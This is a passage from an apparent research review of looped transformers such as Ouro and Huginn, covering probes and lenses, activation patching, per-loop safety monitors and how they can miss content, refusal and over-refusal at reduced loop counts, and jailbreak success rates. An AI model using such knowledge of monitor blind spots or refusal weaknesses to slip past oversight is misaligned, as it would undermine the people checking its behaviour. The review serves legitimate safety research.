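| Ordinary, 0.0003 | 3 | 17–26 | 25–28 | 29–32 | 30–31 | 98–100% |
| Ordinary, 0.001 | 5 | 27–31, or never | never | never | never | 7–17% |
| Ordinary, 0.001, extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 2 | 10–16 | 17 | 20–22 | 24–28 | 86–100% |

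The last two rows come from the study's earlier protocol, in which the training and test data overlapped. In the first two rows, both models solved the puzzle, but the looped model worked through the hops gradually, while the ordinary model made nearly all of them readable in its last eight layers. The extra losses gave the ordinary model a gradual progression too, so looping isn't the only way to get one.

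At the higher learning rate, the looped model solved the puzzle in all five runs and the ordinary model in none. Two of the five ordinary models with extra losses solved it, and the table shows those two.

The number of hops a model made per loop depended on how many loops it was trained with. On walks of eight hops, a two-layer model with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. The main model, with eight loops, took about two loops to make the first hop and later made two hops within one loop. An eight-layer model with only four loops made several hops per loop. A probe for hop 4 would therefore have to read a different loop in each model, even though all three solve the same puzzle.

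The researchers also checked whether the model takes the route the probes assume. On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward and four hops backward end at the same node. When a model with 16 loops was asked for 12 hops, its state contained all 12 forward nodes, with peak selectivities of 0.92 to 0.96. Selectivity for the three nodes on the shorter backward route peaked at 0.29.

To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers patched them. They ran the main model on two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. After a chosen loop, they copied states from one run, the donor, into the other at two positions: the token before the answer and the first digit of the answer. They then ran the remaining loops. If later loops depend on the copied states, the patched run should give the donor's answer.

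On six-hop walks, patching after loop 2 or later made two of five models give the donor's answer every time. A third model did so in 97% of cases when patched after loop 2 and in nearly all cases when patched after later loops, and a fourth needed a patch after loop 6. The fifth, which was right only 76% of the time without a patch, gave the donor's answer in 46–70% of cases. An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the original one.

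A harder version of the test used a donor with the same start node but a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, and later loops looked up the next hop in the prompt, the patched run would switch to the receiving prompt's links halfway through, and its answer would combine parts of both walks. This happened more often than chance in only one of the five models, and in at most 19% of that model's cases. The copied states clearly affect the answer, but they may contain more of the donor's route than the single node the probe reads.

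### Facts stored in the weights

The prompt supplies every link in that puzzle. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) asked when a looped model retrieves facts from its weights. They trained models on invented biographies. Each model ran a shared 11-layer block four or eight times, and after each loop they measured how well a decoder could predict facts such as a person's university.

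Their main decoder was a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a learned correction. For each loop $t$ it applies a fitted matrix $W_t$ and offset $b_t$ to the state before passing it to the model's own normalisation and output head. The researchers expressed its success in bits:

$$M(t) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(t)$$

Here $H_0$ is the uncertainty of a uniform guess, 7.64 bits for a choice among 200 cities, and $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the decoder's average prediction loss in bits. A perfect decoder scores $H_0$, a uniform guess scores 0, and a decoder that is confidently wrong scores below 0.

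When the training loss applied only after the last loop, facts became readable gradually, and this happened later in models that had more facts to store. The table shows how many loops the average score took to reach 95% of its final value. The final values were almost identical, at about 8.9 bits.

| People in the training data | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
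| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The eight-loop models took nearly twice as many loops to reach the same point. As in the puzzle, the models spread their computation over the number of loops used in training, so a result about "loop 2" in a four-loop model doesn't carry over to an eight-loop one.

Massoli and colleagues then trained eight more models with a loss after every loop and a separate normalisation for each loop's output. In all eight, the facts were almost fully readable after loop 1. Because the experiment changed the loss and the readout together, it does not show whether the loss alone would have this effect. Ouro was also trained with a loss after every loop, but its loops all share one output head, so its early loops may not be easier to read than Huginn's.

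The study also examined chains of stored facts, of the type "the teacher of the instructor of A". It used a published model trained with six loops, in which linear probes could decode the people along the chain in the right order. Massoli and colleagues changed only the part of the state that these probes read. If $P$ projects a vector onto the probe's directions, the patched state is

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\mathrm{donor}} - h)$$

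and everything at right angles to those directions stays as it was. On chains of ten facts, a patch at a single token after one of the first five loops led the model to the donor's answer in 79–99% of cases. From loop 2 on, that was 68 to 82 percentage points more often than with random directions of the same number and strength. After loop 1, random directions already produced the donor's answer in 51% of cases, so the result for that loop is less convincing.

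In another control, the donor chain reached the same person by a different route, and patching left the original answer unchanged more than 99.5% of the time. In this model, the next loops rely on the directions the probe found, and these directions seem to represent the person independently of the route. It is still unknown whether models trained on ordinary text behave the same way.

### Huginn and the choice of decoder

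*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looks for similar steps in Huginn, using short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and a prompt to give only the final answer. If Huginn works step by step across its loops, the intermediate result, 17, should become readable before the final result, 34.

Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. For the main analysis, the researchers kept 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They ran the model for 16 loops and recorded each digit's rank among all the tokens a decoder might predict.

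The digits for the intermediate and final results both rose quickly up the ranking in the first few loops, with the final result generally ranked higher. Around loop 6 the order reversed in most examples. The paper suggests that the model may be re-evaluating its answer, but doesn't test this. The expected sequence, first the intermediate result and then the final one, didn't appear. The paper concludes that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but adds that its tools may have missed a subtler one.

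In the same experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the decoder. The researchers used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's two exit layers, as the model does after its last loop. The table shows typical top-ranked tokens from both lenses for the same states.

| Layer in the shared block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "clarification", "spa" |
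| Fourth | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

With the logit lens, the first three layers yielded many numbers and the fourth almost none. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens from the fourth layer were numbers, but almost none from the first two layers were. This pattern repeated on every loop. Someone who used only the logit lens, and only at the end of each loop, would have concluded that Huginn wasn't doing arithmetic.

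The paper suggests that the jump occurs because the fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the first layer of the next loop and the exit layers, which may force it into a different format. For anyone building a monitor, the layer within the loop therefore matters at least as much as the loop number. A decoder that works on layer 3 may fail on layer 4 and work again on layer 3 of the next loop.

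*Inside the Loop* offers several explanations for why its own models showed clear steps and Huginn didn't. One is that the Huginn study trained no probes. The choice of decoder mattered in the small puzzle models, where linear probes found every hop in most training runs but the logit lens tracked the walk in only one run for each loop count. Another is that Huginn's loop count varied at random during training and its training signal reached back through only the last eight loops, so training did less to tie each loop to a fixed step. Ordinary text also rarely has one correct intermediate answer for the model to learn.

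Huginn may also have performed few intermediate steps for a probe to find. With written reasoning suppressed, it solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256 loops. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 25% or 38%, depending on the scoring rule. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) notes that an unreviewed code repository also reports flat accuracy across loop counts and no visible intermediate values for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

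A different decoder did find a hidden intermediate answer in Huginn. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives Huginn the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and looks for "Tokyo" in the state. Its lenses use averaged linear maps to carry a state to a chosen target loop, then decode it there. A lens aimed at loop 4 ranked Tokyo first at loops 2 and 3, one aimed at loop 8 did so at loop 7, and one aimed at loop 12 did so at loops 10 and 11.

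Through any single lens, the answer seems to appear briefly and then vanish. Together, the lenses show that Tokyo was in the state from loop 2 or 3 until the end of the 16-loop run, and that each lens works only over a distance of one or two loops. A per-loop monitor that used a single lens of this kind would stop detecting content that was still in the state.

### Ouro's changing answers

Ouro's developers used the Quora Question Pairs dataset to examine how the model's decisions form. The task is to judge whether two short questions have the same meaning, and many pairs are ambiguous. The developers trained linear probes on the state at each layer of Ouro-1.4B to predict the answer the model would give if it stopped at the end of a particular loop.

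The AUC of these probes rose quickly within a loop, so they could predict that loop's answer from the state well before the loop ended. The AUC then fell partway back at the start of the next loop. A probe on the state at the end of one loop couldn't reliably predict the answer after the next loop.

Loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer on 551 of 1,000 pairs, and loops 2 and 4 on only 361. Beyond loop 4, neighbouring loops agreed on nearly all pairs. For comparison, the developers found that a linear probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning, predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99 before the reasoning had any effect.

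The developers take this as evidence that Ouro's loops contribute to its decision, whereas Qwen's written reasoning seems to justify a decision it has already made. The loops do change the answer, but it is less certain that they do so by reconsidering each pair. With only two possible answers, two unrelated sets of evenly split answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% means that most answers flipped between loops 2 and 4. That could happen if the model simply tended to answer "same" at loop 2 and "different" at loop 4. The agreement counts can't rule this out, since they don't show which answers changed or whether the changes were improvements.

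Either way, the low agreement is a problem for the developers' proposal to run safety checks on a draft from an early loop, because on questions like these a draft from loop 2 would usually differ from the final answer.

The drop in AUC at the start of each loop fits what *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found with its own method. In Huginn, the intermediate answer carried over from loop to loop. In Ouro, the component that held the intermediate answer disappeared at each loop boundary, and the next loop recomputed it.

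Some probes for Ouro may not need refitting on each loop. The reset separates the last layers of one loop from the first layers of the next, but a probe for one physical layer could still find the same information at that layer a loop later. Kirin's probes for whether an answer is correct transferred well among loops 2, 3 and 4. A per-loop monitor for Ouro should probably read a late layer of each loop, after the model has rebuilt the content.

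### What Ouro's states encode and what it says

A model's state often holds information that is missing from its answers. For example, a linear probe may separate right from wrong answers more accurately than the model's own verdicts do. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether more loops close this gap, on the theory that each loop lets the model further process the information already in its state.

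The study tested four Ouro models (the base and Thinking versions of both sizes) with one to eight loops. The models judged whether replies in the BeaverTails dataset were safe and whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each model answered in words, and a linear probe separately classified the same examples from the state at a layer 80% of the way through the model. Each probe was trained on 16,000 labelled examples, split evenly between the two classes.

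With more loops, the gap between the probes and the spoken verdicts narrowed, partly because the verdicts generally improved and partly because the probes slowly got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may degrade the information in the state. The experiment can't rule out that the information stays but becomes harder for a linear probe to read, or moves to a layer or token that the probe didn't cover.

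Chen and colleagues call Ouro's stated verdicts self-verification, but a different model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the mathematics solutions. The results therefore concern how well Ouro judges text it is given, and may not describe how well it detects its own mistakes.

For someone monitoring a looped model, the trend across loop counts matters more than the gap. The model's verdicts improved with more loops while the probe's got worse, so a probe may not work best at the highest loop count. In the one-layer regression model of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, probes improved on every loop. That model received the prompt again on each loop, had a much simpler task, and learned to solve a problem whose solution was the probe's target. Any of these differences may have contributed to the opposite result.

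Chen and colleagues also tested whether Ouro notices information added to its state. For each of 50 concepts, they computed a vector by subtracting the average state over 100 other concepts from the state for that concept. They added the vector on one loop while Ouro generated text, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Another language model graded 64 trials per concept. From the detection rate, the researchers subtracted the rate at which Ouro claimed to notice something when they had injected nothing.

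Ouro detected injected vectors more often when the injection came closer to the final loop. It got better at naming the concept only when the injection came in the final loop. Chen and colleagues conclude that Ouro doesn't monitor its own state continuously as it loops. If Ouro discards part of its state at each loop boundary, an early injection might not survive. A late injection also acts close to the output, where it could make the concept's name more likely without the model detecting the injection.

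### Studies that bear on transfer between loops

Few studies train a probe on one loop and test it on another, but some compare the information that probes can get from different loops. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a probe on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking could tell which of two replies a person had preferred. A linear probe on the last loop's state picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the states of all four loops gave 60.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the earlier loops did not help a linear probe predict preference. This doesn't show that a probe trained on one loop would work on another, because the loops might hold the same weak information along different directions.

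The study also shows how far a probe's score can fall under better controls. Its original version reported 95.2% for a more complex reader and 84.5% for a linear probe. The complex reader's test always placed the preferred reply first, and the reader had learned to favour the first reply, which it chose in 76% of pairs. When scored in both orders, it reached 64.7%. The linear probe's test set contained comparisons derived from its training pairs. A per-loop monitor that compares two states would also need to be tested with the states in both orders.

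Ouro's exit gate also reads the state on every loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares the gate with other rules, selected after training, for choosing which loop supplies the answer. In five of twelve combinations of Ouro model and benchmark, the selected rule gave more accurate answers than the gate on new questions, although several of the differences were small and came from single runs. The best rule depended on the model's size and the benchmark. A signal that the state is ready to read therefore doesn't transfer well even between tasks on similar models, so a monitor that relies on the gate to decide which loop to examine may examine the wrong one.

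Research on "latent reasoning" also covers models such as Coconut and CODI, which add hidden steps by feeding their final state back in as the next input token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studies both. Each hidden step in these models has its own position in the sequence, which later positions can attend to, so the paper's findings can't replace tests on models that repeat layers.

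### Presence, readability and use

Reports on these experiments often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a state contains some information, that a particular decoder can read it, and that the model uses it.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. Ouro receives the prompt only at the first loop, so in the standard design the states of all the tokens at the end of loop 2 determine the answer after loop 3. Those states must therefore contain the information needed for that answer, even though a linear probe couldn't reliably extract it. The information may be spread over several tokens, or be in a form that takes another loop of computation to turn into an answer.

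How much can be read from a loop's state depends on the decoder. In the models that Massoli and colleagues trained with a loss only after the last loop, the output head scored between −94 and −1.2 bits on the states after loop 1, while a tuned lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits on the same states. The output head thus recovered no information about the stored facts, although some models already held, as measured by the tuned lens, most of the information they would ever retrieve.

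A powerful decoder brings the opposite risk, because it can learn the facts itself. To check, the researchers tested the lens on invented people whose biographies the model had not been trained on. The lens did worse than a uniform guess, so it was reading facts the model had learned.

Probes can also decode information that the model no longer needs. In one run of *Inside the Loop*, the output head gave nodes that the walk had already passed a probability of at most 0.10, but linear probes could still decode each of them for about two more loops. A monitor built on such a probe would report where the walk had been. Conversely, a model with 16 loops answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, although linear probes could never decode hops 2 to 7. The model either represented those nodes in a way that linear probes miss or computed the answer another way.

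A monitor can use information that the model itself doesn't use, as long as that information stays correlated with the behaviour being monitored, but a steering vector works only if it changes something that later computation depends on. The patching experiments give good evidence of such dependence in small models trained on puzzles and invented facts. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* leaves patching for Huginn's arithmetic to future work, and the Quora experiment on Ouro only tracked how the answers changed.

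## Harm detection and refusal at different loop counts

Researchers have varied only the loop count in Ouro and Huginn, so if a model then refuses fewer harmful requests, the loop count must be the cause. The results depend partly on whether the requests are plain or disguised.

### Ouro's first safety test

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade. For both model sizes, this rate fell as the loop count rose. It kept falling beyond the four loops used in training, although accuracy on ordinary benchmarks generally declined beyond that point. At four loops, the 1.4B Thinking model received the worst grade on three requests (0.9%) and the 2.6B Thinking model on one (0.3%).

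To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues plotted Ouro-1.4B's states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all starting with "How to". They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The two groups moved apart with more loops, and most of the unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary. They suggest that the model answers unsafely when it has trouble recognising harm. The plot is weak evidence for this because the method doesn't use the harmful and harmless labels. Two groups can overlap along the directions of greatest variation and still be easy to separate along another.

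HEx-PHI also contains only harmful requests. A model that learned to refuse everything would get a perfect score on it.

### Measuring refusal when the text itself changes

Azizi and colleagues added harmless requests and a separate test of harm detection. Their main experiment used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from three public collections. Half of the harmless prompts match harmful ones by topic, so subject matter alone doesn't give the answer away. The main quantity is the refusal gap,

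$$D = \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}] - \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}]$$

which is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. The researchers also measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that received real help. A second language model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, judged the answers, together with a simple check for common refusal phrases.

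At low loop counts, models often produce text that stays on topic but says nothing useful, and a judge can mistake it for harmful help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and scored them in several ways. The success rate was 100% of requests when scoring only checked for refusal phrases, but 50% when another method was used on the same answers. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

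Azizi and colleagues therefore dropped an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences had already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its pairs of neighbouring words were the same word repeated. The table shows their results for three Ouro models after filtering. The last column gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that passed the filter. Refusal and compliance don't add up to 100% because some answers neither refuse nor help.

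| Model | Loops | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap, points | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 27.0% | 43.3% | 58.5% |
| | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 23.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 7.9% | 78.3% | 92.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 13.3 | 62.2% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
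| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 64.4 | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 82.7 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 46.3 | 34.4% | 51.7% | 96.2% |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 80.1 | 5.4% | 78.3% | 100% |
| | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 83.4 | 3.5% | 80.0% | 100% |

The middle rows matter most in practice, since an operator might well halve the loop count to save money. At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its accuracy on mathematics problems, but its harmful compliance rises from 3.8% to 20.5%. Someone who tested only mathematics would miss that rise. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking barely changes at two loops, and its refusals drop only at one loop.

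The refusal gap shrinks when a model refuses fewer harmful prompts or more harmless ones, and the two models differ in how much each contributes. From four loops to one, the gap in Ouro-1.4B falls by 47 points, of which about 22 come from refusing fewer harmful prompts and 25 from refusing more harmless ones. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 57 of the 69 points come from refusing fewer harmful prompts. The paper's claim that shallow models stop refusing therefore fits the Thinking model better than the base model, whose refusals also distinguish much less between harmful and harmless prompts.

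Azizi and colleagues also claim that refusal deteriorates faster than anything else they measured. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its mathematics accuracy, a difference of 24 points (95% interval 5 to 43). In the other two models in the table, refusal also falls further than mathematics accuracy, but the intervals for the difference include zero. The evidence that refusal falls faster than harm detection is much stronger and holds in all three models.

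### How stable the result is

The largest figures in the table are the least reliable. At one loop, the filter kept only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. A larger version of the judge rated 46.9% of the answers to those 98 harmful prompts as compliant, instead of 62.2%. When the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, the rate averaged 33.2% over three runs. Compliance is clearly higher at one loop than at full depth, but 62% is not a precise estimate.

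The two-loop result for this model is more robust. With random sampling, compliance at two loops was 21.0%, close to the original 20.5%. Full-depth compliance rose from 3.8% to 6.8%, so the increase from full depth to two loops was about threefold instead of fivefold. With the larger judge, compliance was 2.7% at full depth and 16.3% at two loops.

Answer length was another possible source of error, because models may write longer or shorter answers at different loop counts, and some use their whole token budget on reasoning. The researchers repeated the test in two ways, first by capping the reasoning and forcing the model to answer, and then by cutting the answers to each prompt to the length of the shortest one at any loop count. Before filtering, the refusal gaps measured with these two methods and with ordinary generation differed by at most 3.5 points at two or more loops, and by at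 most 15.6 points at one.

The fourth method compares the probability the model assigns to a fixed sentence that begins to comply with the probability it assigns to a fixed refusal, without generating any text. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts and 76% of harmless ones. With one loop, the figures were 77% and 78%, so the result hardly depended on whether the prompt was harmful.

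This method gave weaker support for the other models. Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence on about 90% of harmful prompts at full depth and 87% at one loop. Only the size of this preference relative to harmless prompts shifted. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect, although its generated answers clearly became less safe. A preference between two fixed sentences may not predict what a model generates freely.

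### Removing layers from ordinary models

Any model might become less safe with less computation, so as a control Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model with 28 separate layers. When they removed a quarter or more of the layers, the model could no longer solve mathematics problems. With the most layers removed, it gave harmful help on 4.7% of prompts, compared with 8.9% at full depth, mainly because it could hardly help with anything.

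A comparison with a broken model is not very informative, so the researchers also removed just a few layers. With two layers gone, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its mathematics accuracy. A second ordinary model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also kept more of its refusal gap than its mathematics accuracy after losing one layer. In Ouro, by contrast, the refusal gap shrank more than accuracy.

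The Qwen control is still not an equal match for Ouro, because Qwen was not trained to predict from earlier states and removing two layers left only 35% of its answers coherent. An ordinary model trained to predict from its intermediate layers would be a fairer comparison. The control does show that reducing computation does not necessarily damage refusal first. The problem also extends beyond looped models. *SafeStart* (2026) studies a loss of safety in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their component networks for each token, when operators activate fewer of those networks to save computation.

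### Reusing a harm probe on another loop

To test harm detection, Azizi and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe after each loop, using the state at the last token of the prompt. They used 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts and tested each probe on examples left out of its training. They also computed a refusal direction after each loop and measured its cosine with the direction at full depth, which is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

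The table compares a new probe for each loop with the full-depth refusal direction, applied unchanged to the earlier states. Both columns give the AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts.

| Model | Loops | New probe | Full-depth direction | Cosine with full-depth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.412 |
| | 2 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.801 |
| | 4 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 1 |
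| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.486 |
| | 2 | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.910 |
| | 4 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 1 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.842 |
| | 2 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| | 4 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 1 |

After one loop, the state already contains nearly all the information a linear probe can use to recognise harm, so a lack of this information isn't what makes the shallow models comply. The result also weakens the explanation that Zhu and colleagues drew from their plot, because a probe with a fitted direction easily separates harmful from harmless prompts after one loop.

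The direction changes a good deal, with cosines of 0.412, 0.486 and 0.842, or angles of about 66, 61 and 33 degrees. By the third loop, the cosine is above 0.98 in all three models. This fits Kirin's finding that only the probes trained on loop 1 transferred poorly.

Reusing the full-depth direction after one loop lowers AUC less than these angles suggest. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (bell-shaped scores and states that spread equally in all directions), an angle of 66 degrees would reduce an AUC of 0.960 to about 0.76, but the measured value for Ouro-1.4B is 0.880. Real states don't spread equally in all directions, so an operator can't predict how well a probe will transfer from the cosine alone.

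Even at full depth, the refusal direction has a lower AUC than the fitted probe (0.963 compared with 0.982 on Ouro-1.4B), so part of the difference between the two AUC columns is unrelated to loop count. Only the probe was fitted to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Comparing the same refusal direction's AUC at loops 4 and 1 is a better measure of the loss from changing loops. The AUC is about 0.08 lower at loop 1 in the two smaller models and 0.02 lower in the larger one.

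On Ouro-1.4B after one loop, the reused direction ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in 12% of pairs, compared with 4% for a new probe. That difference matters for a monitor. Azizi and colleagues don't report whether the old alarm threshold still works. An operator planning to run one loop should fit a new probe for it. At two or three loops, the old direction may be good enough, provided the operator checks the threshold.

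Ouro's directions are much steadier than those of Qwen3-1.7B, the ordinary control. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction halfway through the layers has a cosine similarity of only 0.115 with the final one. Looping seems to help a direction keep its meaning, though the reason may instead be that Ouro is trained with a loss after every loop.

The probe scores may overstate how well the probes detect harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful prompts on ordinary models. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on prompts like those in the training data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Azizi and colleagues tested their probes on held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, so the probes may partly be detecting the collection's style. When the model runs only one loop, style could be easier to detect than a real judgement of harm.

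Ordinary models can also detect harm and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that, at the end of the user's instruction, their states cluster by harmfulness, while at the end of the fixed markers that follow, they cluster by whether the model refuses. In Ouro, more loops seem to strengthen the connection between harm detection and refusal. Of the three models, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has the refusal direction closest to its final form after one loop, and it also keeps the most refusal behaviour. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but Azizi and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction at full depth reduces refusals.

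### Letting the model choose its loop count

Ouro's exit gate runs almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts, so it does not protect users by spending more loops on harmful requests. At the setting that exits earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. Across all models and settings, the difference never exceeded 0.058 loops. One would expect this from a gate that learned only whether another loop improves the next prediction.

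Azizi and colleagues conclude that the gate doesn't repair the loss of refusal, but their figures for Ouro-1.4B are more favourable to the gate. At the gate's earliest setting, the model averaged about 1.85 loops and had a refusal gap of 70.3 points, close to the 71.2 points it had at full depth. With a fixed count of two loops, the gap was only 53.4 points. All three gaps were measured before the text filter was applied. The gate may give extra loops to the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses, even if its average is the same for both kinds of prompt, but the study doesn't test this. In the two Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed loop count with the same average computation.

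The researchers also calculated the refusal gap for an ideal choice of loop count. For each prompt, they picked the lowest count at which the recorded answer was right, meaning a refusal for a harmful prompt and help for a harmless one. Ouro-1.4B then reached a refusal gap of 89.6 points with an average of 1.5 loops. This is an upper limit, because they chose each count after seeing up to four outcomes, so lucky outcomes could raise the result.

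A more realistic rule used one loop count for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. On Ouro-1.4B, it did little better than a single fixed count, and sometimes slightly worse. Even a perfect harm probe after loop 1 would therefore not help much if it were used only to add loops. It would be more useful for blocking the request directly.

### Safety training at random loop counts

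Azizi and colleagues then tried to repair Ouro-1.4B by training small additional weights on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 worked mathematics problems. One version applied the loss only after the last loop, as standard safety training would. Another applied it after a loop picked at random for each example. The table shows the released model's results alongside each version's average over three training runs.

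| Version of Ouro-1.4B | Loops | Refusal gap, points | Refuses harmless | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 | 26.4 | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 56.5 | 15.1% | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 4 | 73.7 | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Loss after the last loop | 1 | 6.6 | 89.9% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| | 2 | 61.4 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| | 4 | 76.5 | 20.3% | 0.9% | 78.9% |
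| Loss after a random loop | 1 | 43.0 | 54.9% | 1.3% | 29.4% |
| | 2 | 69.3 | 28.3% | 1.2% | 61.9% |
| | 4 | 79.6 | 17.4% | 1.4% | 75.0% |

Training at the last loop also affected the earlier loops, as expected with shared weights, but the effect was a general tendency to refuse. At one loop, this version refused nine out of ten harmless prompts, so its low compliance rate is of little use. Training at random loops taught the shallow model to better distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and the two versions' refusal gaps at one loop did not overlap in any of the runs.

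A third version weighted the losses from the different loops by the exit gate's probabilities. In its only run, it refused 92.6% of harmless prompts at one loop, which was no better than training at the last loop alone.

At two loops, random-loop training raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 15.1% in the released model to 28.3%. It also lowered accuracy at one and two loops. According to the paper, the method does not reduce accuracy at full depth. This is true of the first run, which matched the released model's 78.3%, but the average over the three runs was 75%, a difference of only four problems out of the 120 tested.

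Training at random loop counts also reduced compliance with two kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The highest compliance rate at any loop count fell from 35.4% in the released model to 8.2% for one kind, and from 72.1% to 23.3% for the other. Training at the last loop reduced these rates further, to 6.4% and 15.5%. The advantage of training at random loop counts is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests at low loop counts.

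### The same test on Huginn

The released Huginn has little safety behaviour. At 32 loops, only a third of its answers passed the filter, and 45.5% of those gave harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it safety training first, again in two versions.

| Loops | Last-loop training: refusal gap, points | Harmful compliance | Answers kept | Random-loop training: refusal gap, points | Harmful compliance | Answers kept |
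|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.4 | 19.4% | 11.9% | 0.3 | 0.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 45.3 | 19.4% | 83.5% | 37.9 | 4.0% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 52.3 | 4.0% | 97.3% | 45.8 | 2.7% | 98.5% |
| 32 | 57.0 | 3.1% | 98.1% | 53.2 | 1.9% | 98.8% |

With training at the last loop, harmful compliance rose from 3.1% at 32 loops to 19.4% at four, so the effect isn't limited to Ouro's design. Most of the increase came between eight loops and four. At eight loops, a quarter of full depth, compliance was still only 4%. Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's state settles quickly, so loops 8 and 32 may pass similar states to the output layers.

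Random-loop training kept compliance at or below 4% at every loop count tested, but on Huginn it gave a smaller refusal gap than the standard method at every count from four upwards. At one loop, the gap was almost zero, meaning that the model refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. The low compliance rate there therefore doesn't show that Huginn can recognise and refuse harmful requests after one loop.

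### When more loops increase the risk

In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the base versions of both Ouro models with three automated jailbreak methods on harmful requests from four benchmarks. For each loop count from one to four, they prepared jailbreaks aimed at the model running that many loops, then tried them at all four counts. This makes 192 combinations of benchmark, method and loop counts for each model size. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a classifier judged the answer harmful.

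The table lists these results alongside those of Azizi and colleagues for the same models. The rows judged by Qwen3Guard come from Azizi and colleagues and show harmful compliance after the filter for broken text. For Ouro-2.6B, they measured this on answers cut to equal length and did not run that test at four loops. The rows judged by HarmBench come from Wang and colleagues, who describe no such filter.

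| Model and requests | Judge | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | Qwen3Guard | 27.0% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | HarmBench | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
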